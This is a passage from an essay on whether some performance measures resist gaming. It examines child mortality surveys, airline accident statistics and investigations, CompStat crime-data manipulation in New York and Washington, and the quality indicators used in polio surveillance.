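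Better evidence comes from sites where researchers repeatedly visit every household in an area and record births and deaths as they happen. Deribew, Ojal and colleagues (2016), in *Under-five mortality rate variation*, compared 13 such sites in eight countries with the corresponding DHS reports and found that under-five mortality had declined substantially at most sites over 10 to 15 years. In the Basse area of The Gambia, a surveillance site and the national survey produced similar rates for 2009 to 2012, according to *Under-five mortality in The Gambia*. The sites do not represent whole countries, and having a research centre nearby may itself improve children's care. But their records do not depend on mothers' memories or on a national statistics office, so they come closer than the UN estimates to meeting the third test.

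The surveys also produced results that no government would have invented, such as a 44% rise in child mortality in Zimbabwe between 1988 and 1999 and continuing rises in Lesotho and Swaziland as HIV spread. Ghana's progress was at first understated, whereas Goodhart's law would predict overstatement. In 2008 a monitoring report classed the country as making "No Progress", based on an estimate that its rate had fallen only from 120 in 1990 to 115 in 2007. *Achieving MDG 4 in Sub-Saharan Africa* recounts that two surveys from 2007 and 2008 then suggested considerably more progress.

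Recording early deaths as stillbirths can lower the child mortality rate without saving anyone. The rate covers only children born alive, so if a midwife records a baby who breathed for ten minutes as stillborn, the rate omits that death. Hospitals that are held accountable for newborn deaths have a motive to do this. Household surveys are less exposed because they ask the mother, not the hospital. Surveillance sites can also miss early deaths if the person interviewed doesn't report them. At the Farafenni site in The Gambia, male heads of household answered for the family, and some may not have mentioned a baby who was born out of wedlock or died before being named.

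Relabelling could explain only part of the decline. Newborns (babies in their first 28 days) accounted for 2.3 million of the estimated 4.9 million under-five deaths in 2024. If a quarter of all newborn deaths now went unreported and none did in 1990, the true number of under-five deaths would be about 5.7 million, and the rate would have fallen by 54% since 1990 instead of 60%. That assumption is far too pessimistic. Relabelling could matter much more in a country where most of the remaining deaths occur in the first days of life.

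### Newborns, stillbirths and the children who survive

Even an accurate count of deaths could fail the fourth test if people had sacrificed something comparable to reduce it. The usual concern is newborns, whose mortality has fallen by 45% since 1990, against 60% for all under-fives, and who now account for nearly half of the deaths. Saving a two-year-old counted as much towards the target as saving a one-day-old, and was often cheaper. Sharrow and colleagues report that the death rate from diarrhoea among children aged one month to five years has fallen by 75% since 2000. Newborn deaths from premature birth, which take skilled care in a clinic to prevent, fell by only 30%. But newborns are still much safer than they were in 1990, so this isn't displacement like the cancelled eye appointments in Bristol.

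The rate excludes stillbirths, so the target gave nobody a direct reason to prevent them. Skilled care during labour protects babies both before and just after birth, which should have limited any neglect. Goal 4 also left out the deaths of older children, which offer a more direct test of whether the target diverted effort from deaths it didn't count. If health services had shifted effort away from everyone over five, one might expect mortality at those ages to have stagnated, but between the ages of 5 and 24 it fell by 47% from 1990 to 2024.

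Child development is harder to judge from the mortality rate. A clinic can save a severely malnourished child who then grows up hungry and learns little at school, and the rate will reflect only that the child lived. Many things that prevent deaths, such as clean water and treatment for infections, also help children grow. But anyone who used the mortality rate to measure children's welfare in general would again be using it as a proxy.

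### Slower progress and thinner data

About 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, and progress since 2015 has been more than 60% slower than before, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). Sharrow and colleagues put the annual decline at 3.9% between 2000 and 2015 and 1.5% since. Lange and Klasen had warned in 2015 that Africa's pace was unlikely to last, because exceptional periods rarely do and health services had already made much use of the cheap, simple remedies.

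The slowdown is bad for children, but the fact that it was reported is mildly reassuring about the measure. In New Zealand, reported waiting times kept falling after real improvement had stopped. With child mortality, the agencies that promoted the target, and that still have a new one to meet by 2030, published figures showing that progress had faltered. They also revised their estimates of child deaths slightly upwards from the year before, using new data and better methods.

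The figures stop at 2024, so they do not cover the recent cuts in health aid. Congress approved $9.4 billion for the State Department's global health programmes in 2026, a 6% cut that left maternal and child health funding flat, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026). The administration's plans for spending it look harsher. Advocacy groups calculated that 69 of 79 countries would receive less than in 2024 and eight would receive nothing, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked State Department Budget Shows $888M Moving to US Firms* (2026), although the sums were proposed, not final. Fewer infants with HIV were already getting treatment through the main American programme in late 2025, according to the programme's own data, reported in Mandavilli's *New PEPFAR data show worrying declines in testing and treatment for HIV*.

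In February 2025 the United States also stopped funding the surveys that would reveal the effect, the DHS, which cost about $47 million a year. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* counted 23 countries where surveys were being prepared or carried out at the time. Grants of $39 million from the Gates Foundation and $4 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies kept part of the programme running. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), but the Gates grant ends in 2028 and few other donors have offered money. The DHS had supplied 57% of the data on under-five mortality that the UN used in its 2024 population estimates for the least developed countries, and 80% to 90% of all the input data for some countries.

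Even before the cuts, the 20 countries with the highest child mortality accounted for 44% of under-five deaths but only 11% of the UN group's data. When a country has no new survey, the group has to extend the country's earlier trend, which is downward in most countries. If a clinic there closes and more children die as a result, the published rate could keep falling for several years, and it would then no longer track child deaths even though nobody had gamed it.

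Governments may have to pay for more of the surveys themselves. At the meeting PRB describes, Funmilola OlaOlorun, a researcher at the University of Ibadan, said that Nigeria and other countries can no longer rely on donors to fund them. Paying for the surveys would give governments more control over their data, but a government with worsening child mortality could then avoid a bad result by not holding a survey. A UN task force plans to propose a long-term arrangement in March 2027.

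## Outside investigation: airline accidents

A plane crash, like a homicide, is hard to hide, whereas a government with a worsening child mortality rate can put off its next survey. Outsiders investigate the crash, and under international rules they should be independent of the airline and its regulator. The airline and regulator are both under strong pressure over safety, since a crash can ruin an airline and end careers at the agency that approved the plane. Pilots, unlike hospital managers, also risk their own lives if they cheat.

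### Per flight or per passenger

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, publish the main worldwide figures. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* defines an accident as an event in which a plane's operation kills or seriously injures someone, the plane needs repair, or it goes missing. IATA counts only events that involve a death, the loss of the plane, or major structural damage that costs more than $1 million or 10% of the plane's reserve value, whichever is lower. For 2025, ICAO counted 85 accidents and IATA (2026) counted 51.

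Airlines fly more every year, so a count of crashes or deaths has to be divided by some measure of how much they fly. Barnett (2015), in *World Airline Safety*, used death risk per flight, the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight is killed. He calculated it by adding up the share of passengers killed in each crash and dividing by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1, whether the plane carried 150 people or 50, and a crash that kills 28 of 280 passengers counts as 0.1. In rich countries, the crashes of 2008 to 2014 added up to 5.21 over 131 million flights, a risk of about 1 in 25 million.

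Three years later, in *Airline Safety*, Barnett (2018) came to prefer death risk per boarding, which is passengers killed divided by passengers carried. Between 2008 and 2017, planes in fatal crashes carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 on all flights, so the risk per flight overstated the danger to a typical passenger. In the least developed countries, the death risk was 1 in 800,000 per flight but 1 in 1.3 million per boarding. Neither measure includes distance, because the length of a flight has almost nothing to do with its danger, and deaths per mile would fall if airlines simply flew longer routes.

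The choice matters a great deal when comparing 2025 with 2024:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, fatal accidents per million flights | 0.27 | 0.11 | −60% |
| ICAO, deaths per billion passengers | 65 | 78 | +20% |
| IATA, fatal accidents per million flights | 0.185 | 0.207 | +12% |
| IATA, fatality risk per million flights | 0.06 | 0.17 | nearly tripled |

IATA's fatality risk works like Barnett's risk per flight. The two bodies disagree on whether fatal accidents became more or less common, probably largely because ICAO covers only scheduled flights and IATA includes other commercial flights. Deaths rose mainly because of one crash. On 12 June, an Air India Boeing 787 lost power after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Flight Safety Foundation puts these deaths at 67% of ICAO's total for the year. In January,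 a PSA Airlines jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and three in the helicopter. Anyone choosing a measure after seeing the results could have announced either a large improvement or a large deterioration, but ICAO published both.

What counts as an accident can also change over time. IATA has not raised its $1 million damage threshold since 2005, so inflation has brought milder damage into the count and made progress look smaller than it was. One would expect the opposite from a trade body trying to flatter its members.

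### Fifty years of decline

Over longer periods, the choice of denominator hardly matters. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* summarizes a 2024 study of passenger death risk by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. Worldwide, the risk per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is a 39-fold improvement, or about 7% a year. The figures include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Barnett's older measure, the risk per flight, also fell in rich countries, from 1 in 400,000 in the 1960s to 1 in 25 million in 2008–2014.

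The gains are uneven. In 2018–2022, the risk per boarding was about 1 in 80 million in the two safer groups of countries. In the remaining countries it was 36.5 times as high as in the safest group, though it had also roughly halved since the previous decade.

This case comes close to passing all four tests for a counterexample. Airlines don't seem to have given up any comparable good for safety, since flying also became cheaper and far more common. But the accident figures leave out some deaths that flying causes. Barnett and Reig Torra separately estimated that the spread of Covid-19 on planes led to around 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. These deaths aren't displacement, because nobody neglected infections in order to prevent crashes, but they should still matter to passengers who care about being killed by flying or killing someone else.

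### Who investigates

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes the country where a crash happens responsible for investigating it. That country must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who might interfere. The countries where the plane was registered, operated, designed and built can each send a representative.

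*ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, sets out the reporting rules. After an accident that attracts heavy public attention, the investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days. They later send a draft of the final report to the other countries for comment, and should append any comments they reject. The final report should be public within twelve months if possible. If it is late, the investigators must publish a statement on each anniversary of the crash. A country that wants to protect its airline therefore has to show its draft to another country that may want to protect its aircraft manufacturer.

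An honest accident report may blame the regulators, who licensed the airline and approved the plane, so they need to be kept out of the investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes them, so the NTSB can criticize the FAA without criticizing its own decisions.

Publicity keeps the death count accurate, even without an independent investigation. When a China Eastern plane crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, China's aviation regulator led the investigation, and three years later it had published no final report. The deaths still went into everyone's statistics. But other airlines lacked an explanation of the crash, and investigations help make flying safer by describing faults so that airlines can fix them.

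The investigation system often works badly. IATA found final reports for only 63% of the accidents of 2019 to 2023, and for only 19% in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate. This fits the idea that investigations prevent accidents, but countries that can't afford investigators may also be unable to afford good runways. India's investigators belong to the same ministry that oversees its regulator, and their investigation of the Ahmedabad crash was still open in July 2026. In March 2026 ICAO (2026) adopted new standards meant to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations. They apply from November 2028, according to slides by Thormodsson, and countries' options include handing an investigation to another country or inviting outside observers.

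### Why pilots can report their own mistakes

Most mistakes in the air hurt nobody, and often only the crew knows about them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

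The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

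This lets some careless pilots go unpunished, but punishing them would mostly discourage others from reporting. Such leniency isn't needed for accidents, because investigators will learn of those anyway. Witnesses may still withhold information if they expect prosecution. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Applauds ICAO Amendment to Annex 13* (2006) describes an international change meant to keep safety information from being misused in court against pilots and other operational staff.

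Incident counts depend on people's willingness to report, so they can rise while flying gets safer. Suppose crews have 1,000 near misses in one year and report 20% of them, then have 800 the next year and report 40%. Reports rise from 200 to 320, even though near misses fell by a fifth. According to IATA, reports of false satellite-navigation signals, which can mislead a plane about its position, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. Much of that increase is probably real, given the spread of wars near flight routes, but crews may also have become better at recognizing the problem. An airline that paid its managers to reduce incident reports would very likely get fewer reports and know less about its own planes.

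### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157. In both crashes, a wrong reading from one sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The FAA had certified the plane as safe, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. It had long done this, partly because Boeing had more engineers who understood the designs, but it meant that Boeing helped to award a certificate it needed. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.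 Airline pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

The certificate was a proxy for safety, and it failed as Goodhart's law would predict, but the accident count did not. Boeing could influence what the FAA knew about MCAS, but it couldn't conceal two crashes, and Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators had no stake in defending the certificate. They did have other interests. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and American and French investigators later objected that the Ethiopian final report included too little about the crew's performance.

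Counting crashes would have been a slow way to find the fault. One crash of a new model could be bad luck, and after the first, regulators let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, even though an FAA analysis had estimated that the unfixed fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. After the second crash, China grounded the plane within a day. The FAA followed two days later, citing evidence that the two flights had behaved alike. That similarity was much more informative than the rise from one crash to two. If the fault had caused one crash every twenty years, and nobody had studied the wreckage closely, it might never have been noticed.

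### How much a small count can show

In 2017, the year the MAX entered service, airlines carried four billion passengers and accidents killed seven of them, by Barnett's count. The plane's faulty software did not show up in that year's death count, because a design can be dangerous for some time before it kills anyone.

Small counts also vary by chance. Suppose fatal accidents happen independently, at an underlying average of λ a year. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance of exactly k accidents in a year:

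P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down 60% from ten in 2024, but the improvement could easily be luck. If both years had been equally dangerous, a split at least as uneven as ten and four would still occur about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying average in 2025 is 1.1 to 10.2 accidents a year. An average of 1.1 would produce four or more accidents in only 2.5% of years, and an average of 10.2 would produce four or fewer in only 2.5%. Over 38 million flights, that is 0.03 to 0.27 per million, and the top of the range equals the rate recorded in 2024.

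Death totals are even less reliable, because one crash can add hundreds. ICAO (2025) reported that its total rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024, and it then rose to 387. Barnett calls statistical tests based on numbers of deaths "all but useless" for comparing countries. He also warns against judging a country by a few crashes. Malaysian airlines had no fatal accidents from 2000 to 2007, then lost two full airliners in 2014. Their record from 2000 to 2014 did not differ significantly from the average for similar countries.

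Pooling several years helps, but it makes the measure slower to show changes. At IATA's ten-year average of seven fatal accidents a year, an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved would require about seven years of data before the change and seven after. This makes it hard to tell whether progress has recently stalled. In IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average fatality risk was 0.12 per million flights in both 2019 and 2025. A continued fall of 7% a year would have brought it to about 0.08. But the latest average is based on the equivalent of about 20 planes losing everyone on board, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.07 and 0.17.

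Near misses are common enough to give warning before a crash. After the collision near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB reviewed just over three years of flights at the nearby airport. It found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The records existed before the collision, but no US passenger airline had had a major crash since 2009, and nobody had used the records to close the helicopter route.

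## Events that are hard to hide: homicide and reported crime

Airline crashes are hard to hide but too rare to give much warning, while near misses are common but often go unreported. Similarly, murders are rare but hard to hide because they leave a body. Robberies, burglaries and assaults are far more common, but police usually learn of them from the victim and then decide how to classify them. New York's precinct commanders have had to answer for both kinds of crime since 1994, so we can compare a measure that is hard to fake with several that are easier to fake, in the same agency and under the same pressure.

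### CompStat

The New York Police Department (NYPD) introduced CompStat, a management system, in 1994. Crime figures had previously reached managers three to six months late. CompStat gave them weekly figures for every precinct, and senior officers questioned precinct commanders about them at regular meetings, in front of their colleagues. *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (Sparrow, 2015) quotes Garry McCarthy, a commander at the time who later ran Chicago's police: "if you weren't careful, you could lose an eye." Commanders whose performance fell short often lost their posts, according to the *Expert Report* of two criminologists who have long studied the department, Eli Silverman and retired NYPD captain John Eterno.

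The most important figures were for index crimes, the serious offences that police report to the FBI, such as murder, rape, robbery, burglary and car theft. The NYPD has often publicized an 80% fall in these crimes since 1990. By 2012 at least a third of the 515 largest American police departments had adopted similar programmes, according to Allinson's (2012) review of Silverman and Eterno's book *The Crime Numbers Game*.

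A police chief could not run such meetings on murders alone. A precinct with five murders a year averages one about every ten weeks, so its weekly count is nearly always zero. Weekly questioning has to rely on common crimes, which are the easiest for police to hide.

### How a crime disappears

One way to hide a reported crime is to downgrade it. The NYPD's own auditors found burglaries recorded as larcenies because the report left out the unlawful entry, and larcenies recorded as lost property because the victim had not seen the theft. They also found attempted burglaries, with a broken lock as evidence, recorded as criminal mischief. Police can also undervalue stolen goods so that the theft no longer counts as a felony, or record a series of crimes as a single event. An officer may need to leave out only a sentence, and in borderline cases may honestly believe that the lesser category is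 right.

Police can also keep crimes out of the figures by discouraging victims from reporting them. In October 2009 Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded a supervisor telling officers not to take a robbery report if the victim would not go back to see the detectives. Suppressed reports are harder to detect than downgraded ones, because an auditor can compare the first and last versions of a downgraded report, while an unwritten report leaves no record unless the victim called the emergency number. In 2010 the NYPD began contacting people who had called about robberies and burglaries to check whether officers had handled their cases properly. Sparrow notes that these checks led it to seek sanctions against 173 officers over the next two years. The audits still missed anyone who had tried to report a crime in person. A committee of former prosecutors that reviewed the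 NYPD's controls in 2013 thought that suppressed reports might distort the figures more than downgraded ones.

Police can also declare a reported crime unfounded, meaning they have concluded it did not happen. This is sometimes correct, since some people falsely report their cars stolen to collect insurance.

Most of these methods don't work for murder, because its discovery doesn't depend on the victim making a report. Somebody finds the body, and somebody outside the police has to certify the death. If the death looks suspicious, a medical examiner classifies it as homicide, suicide, accident, natural or undetermined. Health officials then count death certificates separately from the police. To hide a murder, a police commander would need a doctor in another agency to make a mistake or cooperate, and the family not to object.

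Some murders still go uncounted. Sparrow cites the criminologist Carl Klockars, who warned that killings may pass as suicides, accidents or missing-person cases, especially when the victims are homeless people or others whom nobody misses for long. In Chicago, journalists found that police had reclassified suspicious deaths as "noncriminal death investigations". One case was a woman found naked in an abandoned warehouse, with signs that someone had gagged her and tied her to a chair. Homicide counts are much harder to falsify than burglary counts, but a department that controls the classification can still hide some killings.

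### What retired officers remembered

In 2008 Silverman and Eterno sent an anonymous questionnaire to retired members of the union for captains and higher ranks, and 491 replied. Of the 309 who had served since CompStat began, 160 knew of changes made to crime reports after the incident, and 78% of those 160 considered at least some of the changes unethical. That is about 125 people, or 40% of the 309. The 309 also recalled more pressure from managers to downgrade crimes, and less emphasis on accurate statistics, than earlier commanders did.

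A second survey, in 2012, drew 1,962 replies from retired officers of all ranks:

| | Before CompStat | First years, to 2001 | 2002 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew personally of manipulated crime reports | 30% | 35% | 56% |
| Felt high pressure to stop and frisk people | 9% | 19% | 35% |
| Felt high pressure to respect constitutional rights | 45% | 47% | 36% |

The first row groups officers by when they retired. Nearly a third of those who retired before CompStat already knew of some manipulation, which suggests that it did not begin with CompStat. Manipulation seems to have become much more common only after 2001. Silverman and Eterno write that crime had already fallen 60% by then. If the whole decline was 80%, three-quarters of it came before the period in which most retirees knew of manipulation. Similarly, gaming spread in New Zealand's emergency departments once the easier improvements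 were gone. Sparrow compares continued pressure at that stage to a power screwdriver that keeps turning after the screw is in and damages the work.

These surveys can't show how many crimes were missing from the statistics. Officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and several respondents may have had the same case in mind. An officer who retired in 2003 might have been remembering something from 1990. The two criminologists wrote their expert report for Schoolcraft, who was suing the city, but they had already done both surveys by then. I would trust the surveys on whether manipulation was widespread, but not on its size.

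### Checks from outside the police

Franklin Zimring, a criminologist who credits the NYPD with much of the fall in crime, compared police figures for homicide, robbery, burglary and car theft with outside records, including health statistics, insurance claims and surveys of victims. According to Allinson, Zimring found that the police figures closely matched these records. He accepted that every police force he knows of downgrades and underreports some crimes, but thought the effect too small to discredit New York's figures.

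Silverman and Eterno replied that the medical examiner's office is not free of police influence. They also objected to the insurance claims because, they said, police since 1999 had questioned victims of car theft at length and made them return to the scene, which discouraged many from filing claims. If so, this treatment could have lowered both claims and police figures even if thefts hadn't fallen. But that objection doesn't apply to surveys of victims or to the years before 1999.

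Zimring's four crimes did not include assault, where the evidence is worse for the police. The NYPD reported nearly 50% fewer assaults in 2006 than in 1999. Over the same years, visits to the city's emergency rooms for assault rose from 25,181 to 47,779. Better hospital records, or more people seeking treatment for minor injuries, could explain some of that increase. But hospital admissions for assault injuries, which should be less affected by either, also rose, by 15%. The hospital figures make it hard to believe that assaults halved, but they don't prove Silverman and Eterno's claim of manipulation.

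Police have particular discretion in classifying assaults as felonies or misdemeanours. Between 2000 and 2009, recorded felony assaults fell by 42%, while misdemeanour assaults, which the NYPD did not publish at the time, fell by 9%. If felony assaults had actually fallen by only 9%, police would have had to downgrade or suppress about 36% of them by 2009. Alternatively, serious violence may have fallen faster than minor violence.

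National data allow a cleaner test of one kind of manipulation. Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, used FBI records from large American cities between 1990 and 2013 to compare how often police declared crimes unfounded before and after their department adopted CompStat or a similar system. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between cities and national changes from year to year. After adoption, the share of reported rapes that police declared unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points, a 28% increase relative to the average of 6.8%.

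Eckhouse found no meaningful change in that share for murder or car theft. This is evidence against better record-keeping as the cause of the rise, because noting the outcome of cases more carefully should have raised the share for those crimes too. Her explanation for the difference is that many people wrongly believe false rape reports are common, which gives police an excuse to dismiss real ones. The test assumes that genuinely false reports did not become more common just when departments adopted CompStat, which seems reasonable. It also misses suspicious deaths that police never classify as murders, as in Chicago, because there is then no murder report to declare unfounded.

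The reply that manipulation was real but too small to explain the fall in crime is convincing for the long decline. Suppose New York recorded 100 index crimes in 1990 for every 20 it records now. Even if police hid none in 1990 and hide half now, the true figure has fallen from 100 to 40, a drop of 60%. The reply is weaker over short periods. If a commander reports a 7% drop for the year, hiding another 7% of the crimes is enough to produce the whole drop. CompStat judged commanders on these short-term changes, so the figures that affected their careers were the least reliable.

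None of this shows that CompStat caused the decline. Eckhouse found no fall in reported serious crime after cities adopted it, either for all index crimes together or for murder alone. Manipulation would tend to lower reported crime, so it can't easily explain the lack of a fall. Cities might have changed in other ways when they adopted the system, and an average over many cities could hide a real effect in New York. Still, New York's murder count may have stayed accurate during a decline that CompStat meetings did little to cause.

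### Washington, D.C.

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department began adopting parts of CompStat in 2002. In August 2025 President Trump put the department under federal control for a month, claiming that violent crime was getting worse. City officials replied that it was already falling, and the accuracy of the department's figures became the subject of a national political dispute.

The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee made the strongest claim about intent. On 14 December 2025 it published an interim staff report, summarized in the press release *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report Revealing D.C.'s Police Chief Deliberately Manipulated Crime Data* (2025). According to the majority, the police chief, Pamela Smith, "pressured and at times directed" commanders to manipulate the data, partly by making more use of lesser charges that the published figures leave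 out. The majority based this on interviews with eight current and former district commanders. Smith had announced her resignation six days before the report was published.

Five days later, in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), the committee's Democratic staff drew the opposite conclusion from the same interviews. They wrote that nobody had directed the commanders to "intentionally manipulate" crime data, and they quoted several who denied feeling any such pressure. They also wrote that all eight had testified that crime was down since 2023. It is hard to judge between the two accounts because each side chose its own excerpts and the majority had not published the transcripts.

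The Democratic staff also cited a leaked draft from a separate investigation by the US Attorney's Office. By the staff's count, the draft identified only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm and ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assaults with a dangerous weapon. The draft also criticized police leaders for increasing the pressure to reduce crime, which is different from telling people to falsify records. Newsday (2026) describes the office's overall finding more harshly, reporting that police had misclassified a significant number of reports to make crime look lower. Neither the office nor the House committee found grounds for criminal charges.

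In May 2026 the interim police chief announced that 13 officers were on administrative leave because of an internal investigation into the statistics. By late July, 11 were still on leave and two had, in the department's words, "separated from services", which could mean that they were dismissed or that they left by choice.

That month, the D.C. Office of the Inspector General published another report, *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), which found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in the department's controls between 2015 and 2025. The report did not set out to test whether past figures were right, and it neither found deliberate fraud nor ruled it out. Some of the people its inspectors interviewed described supervisors influencing classifications to match the crime trends they expected or wanted.

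The controls were weak. Around 2013 Washington's police department disbanded the unit that independently checked whether classifications fitted the facts in each report, and never replaced it. In the current computer system, authorized users could change the classification of an approved report without a second approval and without telling the officer who wrote it. The department has agreed to restore independent review, but it declined to compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports, arguing that call operators are not trained to classify crimes. The Office of the Inspector General asked it to reconsider. New York had used such calls since 2010 to look for crimes that officers never recorded, but Washington still has no plan for a similar check.

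The department counted 126 homicides in 2025, while the FBI counted 116. The inspector general considers both figures correct, because the two systems use different definitions and dates and cover different agencies. Much of the FBI's data comes from the department's own reports, so it is not an independent check. The FBI's data could reveal a case that police had moved into a category missing from the city's public figures, but not a robbery that nobody recorded.

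Assaults leave more room for judgement than homicides do. A pepper-spray attack may be a simple assault under the city's law but an aggravated assault under the FBI's rules. The House staffs disagreed mainly about assaults and gun offences of this kind, and an honest officer could classify many of them in ways that would either include them in the published total or leave them out. A fall in homicides is therefore better evidence than an equal fall in recorded assaults that the city became safer. Emergency-room visits for gunshot wounds, which the Democratic staff also listed, would be a useful second check because hospitals record survivors as well.

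### What a murder count leaves out

A homicide count depends on how many deaths remain unexplained. Suppose a city records 300 homicides and 60 deaths of undetermined cause, and ten years later records 200 homicides and 120 undetermined deaths. Recorded homicides fell by 33%. If a third of the undetermined deaths were homicides in both years, the true number fell by 25%, from 320 to 240. If all of them were, it fell by only 11%, from 360 to 320. Researchers should look at both categories together, especially if the undetermined one has grown.

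Better trauma care can also reduce homicides without reducing violence. If 250 of the 1,000 people shot in one year die, and better surgery cuts that to 200 of 1,000 in a later year, homicides fall by 20% even though just as many people are shot. This is a real improvement if the goal is for fewer people to die by violence, but if the goal is less violence, the homicide count has become a less accurate measure even though nobody has manipulated it.

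The harms of policing are a more serious omission. CompStat came to track not only crimes but also stops, summonses and arrests, which officers can increase whenever they like. Eckhouse explains why they would with a simple model. Let *m* be the chance that a supervisor checks an officer's work, *z* the penalty for having nothing to show, and *p* the chance that a long investigation has produced a result by then. The expected penalty is *mz* for an idle officer, (1 − *p*)*mz* for one working on the investigation, and zero for one who makes minor arrests. If *p* is 0.3, the investigator faces 70% of the idle officer's expected penalty, despite working hard on something more valuable. More checking makes idleness less attractive, but it also pushes officers away from slow work and towards easy arrests.

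The evidence fits this model. Eckhouse found that adopting CompStat was associated with at least 3,500 more arrests for minor offences per city each year, even excluding New York. In Silverman and Eterno's survey, pressure to stop and frisk people rose as pressure to respect their rights fell. Police may have stopped many people who had done nothing wrong, and a homicide count does not measure such stops.

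New York's homicide count passes the first three tests for a counterexample fairly well, but whether it passes the fourth is doubtful. When police repeatedly search an innocent teenager on his way home, he loses something that people could reasonably refuse to give up for a lower crime rate. Some people might accept that exchange if the stops prevented many murders, but if Eckhouse is right that the extra arrests came with no fall in serious crime, the city may have imposed much of this harm without any benefit.

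## Checking the search as well as the count: polio

Polio infections are harder to count than murders because most leave no visible sign. Fewer than 1% of them cause paralysis, and people without symptoms can still spread the virus. A country that reports no cases may be free of polio, or it may not be looking hard enough. Suppose one infection in 200 causes paralysis and the virus has infected 300 children in a remote province. The chance that it has paralysed none of them is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. If health workers find only half of the paralysed children, the chance that they report no cases is 47%.

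The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO and UNICEF, has been trying to reduce polio cases to zero since 1988, when 125 countries reported the disease. It has spent more than $20 billion and missed at least six of its own deadlines, so its leaders are under pressure to report progress. GPEI also measures how well each country searches for cases, to judge whether a report of zero is credible.

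### From a weak limb to a gene sequence

The search covers every child under 15 who develops acute flaccid paralysis (AFP), a sudden weakness that leaves a limb floppy. Polio causes AFP, but so do several other conditions, and it takes a laboratory to tell them apart. In Nigeria, as Hamisu, Etapelong and colleagues (2023), in *Experience and findings from surveillance peer review in Nigeria, August 2017-May 2019*, describe it, the search runs roughly as follows:

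1. A parent takes the child to a clinic, sometimes because a traditional healer, medicine seller or community leader has spotted the weakness.
2. The clinic alerts the local disease surveillance officer, who records when the paralysis began. If possible, a WHO coordinator checks that the child really has AFP.
3. The officer collects two stool samples and sends them, chilled, to a WHO-accredited laboratory.
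4. The laboratory tries to isolate poliovirus and tests whether any virus it finds is wild or comes from the oral vaccine.
5. A laboratory sequences part of the virus's genome and compares it with earlier samples to trace where the virus came from.

Clinics also have to file a report every week or month even if they have seen no AFP. Otherwise nobody could tell a clinic without cases from one that had stopped reporting.

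### Two measures of the search

Maes, Diop and colleagues (2017), in *Surveillance Systems to Track Progress Toward Polio Eradication*, define the two main indicators of quality:

- The *non-polio AFP rate* is the yearly number of AFP cases with a cause other than polio per 100,000 children under 15. It should be at least 2.
- *Stool adequacy* is the share of AFP cases with two samples taken at least 24 hours apart, within 14 days of the start of paralysis, that reach an accredited laboratory in good condition. It should be at least 80%.

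GPEI's *Surveillance Indicators* sets the target rate at only 1 where polio is not endemic. The rate is useful because other illnesses paralyse some children everywhere, and officers who don't find those children would probably miss a child with polio too.

In an invented district with 400,000 children under 15, officers report 12 AFP cases in one year, and the laboratory finds no polio. The non-polio AFP rate is 12 ÷ 4 = 3 per 100,000, which meets the target. But only nine of the 12 children, or 75%, gave adequate samples, which is below the target for samples. The district's count of zero polio cases is therefore less convincing than it looks, because the tests on the other three children could have missed the virus.

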